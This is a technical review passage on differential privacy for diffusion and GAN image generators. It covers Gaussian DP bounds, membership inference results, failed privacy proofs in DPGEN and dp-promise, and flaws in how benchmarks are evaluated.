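Gaussian differential privacy describes the whole curve with one number, μ. As *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) explains, finding out whether a record was in the data is then as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, the largest share of members that any test can detect is

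Φ( Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ )

and μ converts to the usual pair by

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 10 corresponds to a μ of about 2.0, and ε = 1 to a μ of about 0.27. The table compares the limits that follow from the (ε, δ) pair alone with those that follow from the full curve.

| Non-members wrongly flagged | ε = 10, pair alone | ε = 10, full curve | ε = 1, pair alone | ε = 1, full curve |
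|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.99% | 14% | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 1% | over 99.99% | 37% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 10% | over 99.99% | 76% | 27% | 16% |

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) makes the same comparison at ε = 8 and concludes that the (ε, δ) pair alone significantly understates the protection. Even so, 37% is high for a medical dataset. The attack on unprotected CIFAR-10 models detected 71% of training images at the same error rate.

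A DP-SGD run consists of thousands of noisy releases on random batches, so the Gaussian curve only approximates it. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *dp-promise*, use the approximation

μ ≈ q · √( T · (e^(1/σ_DP²) − 1) )

where q is the sampling rate and T the number of updates. For Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' MNIST run, which they reported as ε = 10, this gives μ ≈ 1.56 and a detection limit of 22% at a 1% error rate.

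### Attacks on privately trained models

These limits assume an attacker who knows every other image in the dataset and sees every noisy gradient, but real attackers usually have only the finished model. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) tries to explain why large values of ε work well in practice and derives a separate measure of practical membership privacy for the Gaussian mechanism.

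*DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) tested five membership inference attacks on diffusion models trained on 1,000 CelebA faces. The attacker submits a noisy image and a noise level, and receives the network's prediction of the noise. The paper's own attack, also called DIME, combines the distance between the candidate image and the model's implied reconstruction with the spread of the training images near that reconstruction. Both should be small for a training image.

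The table compares one model trained without privacy and three trained with DP-SGD, all for 500 passes over the data. The second column gives the range of AUC over the five attacks, where 50% is equivalent to random guessing. The last two columns give the share of members detected when the attack wrongly flags 1% of non-members.

| Training | AUC, all attacks | Members detected, all attacks | Members detected, DIME |
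|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 75–87% | 10.2–22.4% | 22.4% |
| ε = 10 | 48–53% | 0.8–1.4% | 0.8% |
| ε = 4 | 48–52% | 0.2–1.4% | 1.2% |
| ε = 1 | 50–52% | 0.4–1.8% | 0.4% |

The test half of the data contained 500 members, so guessing would detect about five of them. The best attack on a private model detected nine, or 1.8%. Do and Alabi call DP-SGD a complete defence, but their table doesn't show how good the private models' images were. Those models may have learned very little from 1,000 faces, which would also leave them with little to leak.

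*On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* found more leakage on MNIST. To learn how scores differ between members and non-members, the attacker trained 20 copies of each type of model, called shadow models, on other digits with known membership. The attacker's advantage, shown in the table in percentage points, is the share of members flagged minus the share of non-members flagged. The last row is the largest advantage that Gaussian noise allows at δ = 10⁻⁵. It equals 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, a formula that *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) derives.

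| Model | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 57 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| GAN, fixed update ratio | 49 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GAN, adjusted update ratio | not tested | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian limit | none | 68 | 42 | 11 |

At ε = 1, the diffusion model and the better GAN had almost the same FID (72.9 and 73.2), so image quality doesn't explain the difference in leakage there. But the attacks weren't equally strong. The attacker used a likelihood-ratio test on the denoising loss for diffusion models, but for GANs fed the discriminator's raw output to a trained classifier. The theoretical argument in the same paper compares upper bounds on leakage, and a higher bound for diffusion doesn't prove that it leaks more.

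The result at ε = 1 also looks odd, because the attack's advantage of 10 points is close to the maximum any attacker could achieve, yet its AUC was only 52%. I would want to see the result repeated with several target models before relying on it.

### Why these attacks are not audits

An audit tries to prove a claimed ε wrong. The auditor trains the model with and without specially constructed images, attacks it, and computes a lower bound on the true ε:

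ε ≥ ln( (share of members detected − δ) / share of non-members flagged )

If a model's published guarantee is ε = 1 but an attack detects 10% of members while flagging 1% of non-members, the true ε is at least 2.3, so the proof or the code contains an error.

Ordinary attacks are too weak to check a claimed ε at the values diffusion papers use. DIME detected 22.4% of members in the model trained without any privacy, which implies only that ε is at least 3.1. If a bug left the noise out of a training run reported as ε = 10, this test would not catch it. Near-chance results for private models are encouraging evidence that these models resist those attacks, but the results can't confirm that the training code is correct.

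Gong and colleagues reviewed the evaluations of thirteen methods, only two of which had been tested empirically for privacy in their original papers. The PrivImage paper used a membership inference attack, and the Private Evolution paper compared generated images with their nearest private images. Gong and colleagues didn't audit the methods in their own benchmark. They explain that most existing audits target classifiers, tabular data or DP-SGD itself, and that some of the benchmarked methods don't use DP-SGD. They also point to the methods' formal guarantees, but acknowledge that audits can reveal faulty implementations and call for research on auditing image generators.

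### One person, several images

The guarantee usually covers one image. If a patient has two scans in the dataset, removing both takes two steps, and applying the definition twice gives

Pr[both scans] ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[neither scan] + δ) + δ

where each Pr is the probability of the same outcome. The factor becomes e^(2ε) and δ becomes δ(1 + e^ε). For five scans at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the guarantee weakens to ε = 5 and δ = 0.00086. The pair alone then puts no useful limit on detection at a 1% error rate, since e⁵ is 148.

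The full curve gives a better answer, because μ grows in proportion to the number of images.

| Images of one person | Detection limit, ε = 1 | Detection limit, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 37% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 95% |
| 5 | 16% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

A person with twenty photographs in a face dataset has practically no guarantee, even at ε = 1. Do and Alabi accounted for this in their test by never putting photographs of the same person among both the members and the non-members. Otherwise, a photograph the model had never seen could look like a member because the model had learned from other pictures of the same face.

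A hospital can make the privacy guarantee cover each patient rather than each image by sampling whole patients for each batch, averaging the gradients of each patient's scans, and clipping that average to length C, so that no patient can change the batch's gradient sum by more than C. This makes the effective dataset smaller. With 3.5 scans per patient, the noise is roughly 3.5 times as large relative to the signal for the same ε and number of updates.

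Differential privacy also doesn't hide what most of the images have in common. If every X-ray has the hospital's name printed in one corner, the generator may learn to print it too, since removing one patient's scan hardly changes that pattern. The generated scans may also reveal what share of the hospital's patients have a certain disease. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover photographs used for public pretraining.

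### Two proofs that failed

DPGEN (2022) claims to protect images through randomised response, an old technique for surveys with sensitive questions. A respondent with k possible answers gives the true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). With three answers and ε = 1, these are 58%, 21% and 21%. Any answer is at most e^ε times as likely from one person as from another, so the method is ε-differentially private.

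DPGEN adds noise to a training image, then uses randomised response to choose which clean image the network should move towards. The privacy proof needs a list of possible answers that doesn't depend on the private data, but DPGEN's list consists of the private images themselves. Dockhorn and colleagues give a simple counterexample using two datasets that differ only in their first image. The first dataset's first image has a positive probability of being chosen when DPGEN uses that dataset and zero probability when it uses the second, so DPGEN can't satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε.

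They also found that DPGEN narrows its list to the private images nearest the noisy one without accounting for that step. Fixing the method would require choosing the list in advance, and they doubt that a finite list suitable for images would be easy to make. Wang and colleagues accepted the criticism and left DPGEN out of their comparison.

Their own method, dp-promise, then ran into a related problem. It treats the noise that diffusion training adds to images as privacy noise. At high noise levels, it trains the network with ordinary gradients, without clipping them or adding noise to them, and at lower levels it uses DP-SGD.

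The privacy argument for the first phase starts with the noisy image. With pixel values between −1 and 1, two 32 × 32 colour images differ by a vector of length at most 2√3,072, or about 111. The diffusion noise at timestep 900 has a standard deviation of about 50, so releasing one noisy image is a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 111/50, or about 2.2. Random sampling strengthens the guarantee. Wang and colleagues treat the rest of the training as post-processing.

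However, post-processing may use only the noisy image, and the loss also uses the exact noise that the code added, because the network learns to predict that noise. Gong and colleagues point out that the noisy image and the noise together reveal the original. If a pixel is 0.5 and the noise is 60, the noisy pixel is 60.5, and subtracting 60 recovers 0.5. Someone who sees only the trained weights may not be able to do this, but the proof no longer limits what they can learn. Gong and colleagues therefore excluded dp-promise from their benchmark. Neither critique records a reply from the developers of the method it criticises.

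DPGEN's analysis is meant to protect the target of the training loss, but it does not account for the noisy image that the network receives. The analysis in dp-promise covers the noisy image but not the target.

If a program adds too little noise or fails to clip some gradients, the privacy proof is still valid, and correcting the code restores the guarantee. DPGEN's error is in the proof itself, so even a perfect implementation would not provide the guarantee. Dockhorn and colleagues checked its published code and found that it draws its answers from the private images, as the paper describes. A careful reader can find an error in a proof without running anything, but finding a coding mistake requires reading the code or auditing the trained model.

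Some errors come from using a correct formula outside the range where it holds. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that the classical rule for a single Gaussian release fails when ε is large, and lists many papers that misuse it. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the rule gives a noise multiplier of 0.485, but a single release needs 0.50. With the smaller multiplier, the true δ is more than twice the stated one. Dockhorn et al. and Wang et al. quote the rule without saying that it holds only for small ε, but neither paper uses it to compute the total ε.

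### Costs and definitions behind the same ε

Most papers count only the final training run toward ε. If an owner trains ten models with different settings, each at ε = 1, their combined μ is 0.27 × √10, or 0.85, for a total ε of about 3.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Publishing only the best model reveals less than publishing all ten, but choosing it by its score on private images also leaks information unless the owner adds noise to the scores.

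Gong and colleagues, like Dockhorn and colleagues, don't count the privacy lost through hyperparameter tuning, and they say the field generally overlooks it. To limit the problem, they mostly kept the default settings in each method's published code. Those defaults may still reflect earlier tuning on the same datasets, since most of these papers test on MNIST and a few other standard ones.

The meaning of ε also depends on how a paper defines neighbouring datasets. In most diffusion papers, they differ by the addition or removal of one image, but in others they differ by the replacement of one image with another. In DP-SGD, adding or removing an image changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most the clipping norm C. Replacing an image can change the sum by 2C, because it amounts to removing one image and adding another. For the same noise and δ, a model with ε = 1 under the first definition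 has an ε of up to about 2.2 under the second.

In the benchmark, DP-MERF, DP-NTK and DP-Kernel used the replacement definition. Gong and colleagues prove that these three methods can switch to the add-or-remove definition without changing their noise or their ε. Each method adds noise to an average over m images, and replacing an image changes that average by at most 2/m. Adding an image also changes the number of images in the average, but the limit is still 2/m.

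δ should be well below 1/N, but Gong and colleagues say that many papers use 10⁻⁵ regardless of dataset size. For CelebA's 162,770 training faces, 1/N is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, so 10⁻⁵ is too large. Dockhorn and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for CelebA. The benchmark sets δ to 1/(N · log N), which is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ for its 55,000 MNIST images. Noise that gives ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives ε of about 10.8 at this stricter δ, so the choice of δ makes comparisons slightly unfair but rarely changes the overall conclusions.

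### Choosing a classifier on the test images

Gong and colleagues found that the code for Private Evolution, GS-WGAN, DP-LoRA, DP-FETA and PrivImage chose the version of a classifier that did best on the real test images, then reported its accuracy on those same images.

Choosing the version with the highest test accuracy makes the reported score too high, because the best of many measurements is partly lucky. Suppose 50 versions all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 10,000 test images, each measured accuracy varies by about 0.4 points by chance. If the errors were independent, the best version would score nearly 81%. The choice also uses private test images without adding noise, so it breaks differential privacy for those images. The generator and its synthetic images keep their original guarantee.

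DPDM and DP-LDM used synthetic images to choose the version, which avoids both problems. But the version that does best on synthetic images may do poorly on real ones. At ε = 1, Gong and colleagues found that choosing this way lowered accuracy by an average of 4.48 points across the seven datasets, compared with choosing on the test set. The largest drop was for DP-LoRA on MNIST, from 76.6% to 25.8%.

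The benchmark's main results rely on noisy validation, which adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to the number of separate validation images that each version labels correctly, then chooses the version with the highest noisy count. This lowered accuracy by only 1.33 points.

One validation image changes each count by at most 1, so little noise is needed. At ε = 1, the noise typically shifts a count by about one image, out of 5,000 for MNIST. The procedure reveals only which version was selected, so saving more versions doesn't increase the privacy loss.

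The validation step doesn't add to the total ε either, because no private image is in both the training and validation sets. The total is the larger of the training ε and the validation ε, which the benchmark sets equal. This holds for individual images, but a patient with scans in both sets incurs both privacy losses, so a hospital should split its data by patient.

The 1.33-point gap is probably a better estimate of the inflation than the 4.48-point gap, which also includes the harm from choosing a poor version. But even the smaller gap contains some random variation. On MNIST, DP-LoRA scored 82.2% when the version was chosen by noisy validation, 5.6 points more than when it was chosen by test score. The two results must come from different training runs, because no choice among the same saved versions can beat the one that does best on the test set.

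Using noisy validation instead of selection on the test images can change which method scores higher. On Camelyon at ε = 1, DP-FETA led DPDM by 84.6% to 83.3% with selection on the test images, but DPDM led by 80.6% to 77.3% with noisy validation. Papers that compared their own test-selected scores with DPDM's published ones also gave their methods a small advantage.

Weak classifiers also make the scores less reliable. Gong and colleagues note that the best classifier in DP-MERF's evaluation reached only 87.9% accuracy when trained on real Fashion-MNIST images, compared with 94.4% for a modern network. A classifier that can't make full use of real images may also fail to show differences between two sets of synthetic ones.

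### What FID misses

FID's features come from a network trained on colour photographs, so they may respond more to the blurred edges of an enlarged MNIST digit than to whether the digit is readable. They also may not capture what a doctor would look for in tissue slides and X-rays.

FID is also unreliable on small datasets. It compares the covariance of 2,048 features, and a hospital with 1,000 scans has too few to estimate that covariance well. Even two random halves of those scans would have an FID well above zero.

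Gong and colleagues add several other measures, but these are also flawed on unusual images. The Inception Score, which is higher when classifications are confident and varied, ranks DP-MERF above DPDM on MNIST (2.64 against 2.07), although DP-MERF's FID is 106 and DPDM's is 4.4. ImageReward, a model of human preferences, gives the two nearly the same score (−2.23 and −2.00).

Feature Likelihood Divergence is meant to penalise copying as well as poor quality, and a negative value suggests that the synthetic images are better than the originals. On Camelyon, the diffusion model pretrained on ImageNet scored −5.9, but a classifier trained on its images was about three points less accurate than one trained on the real slides.
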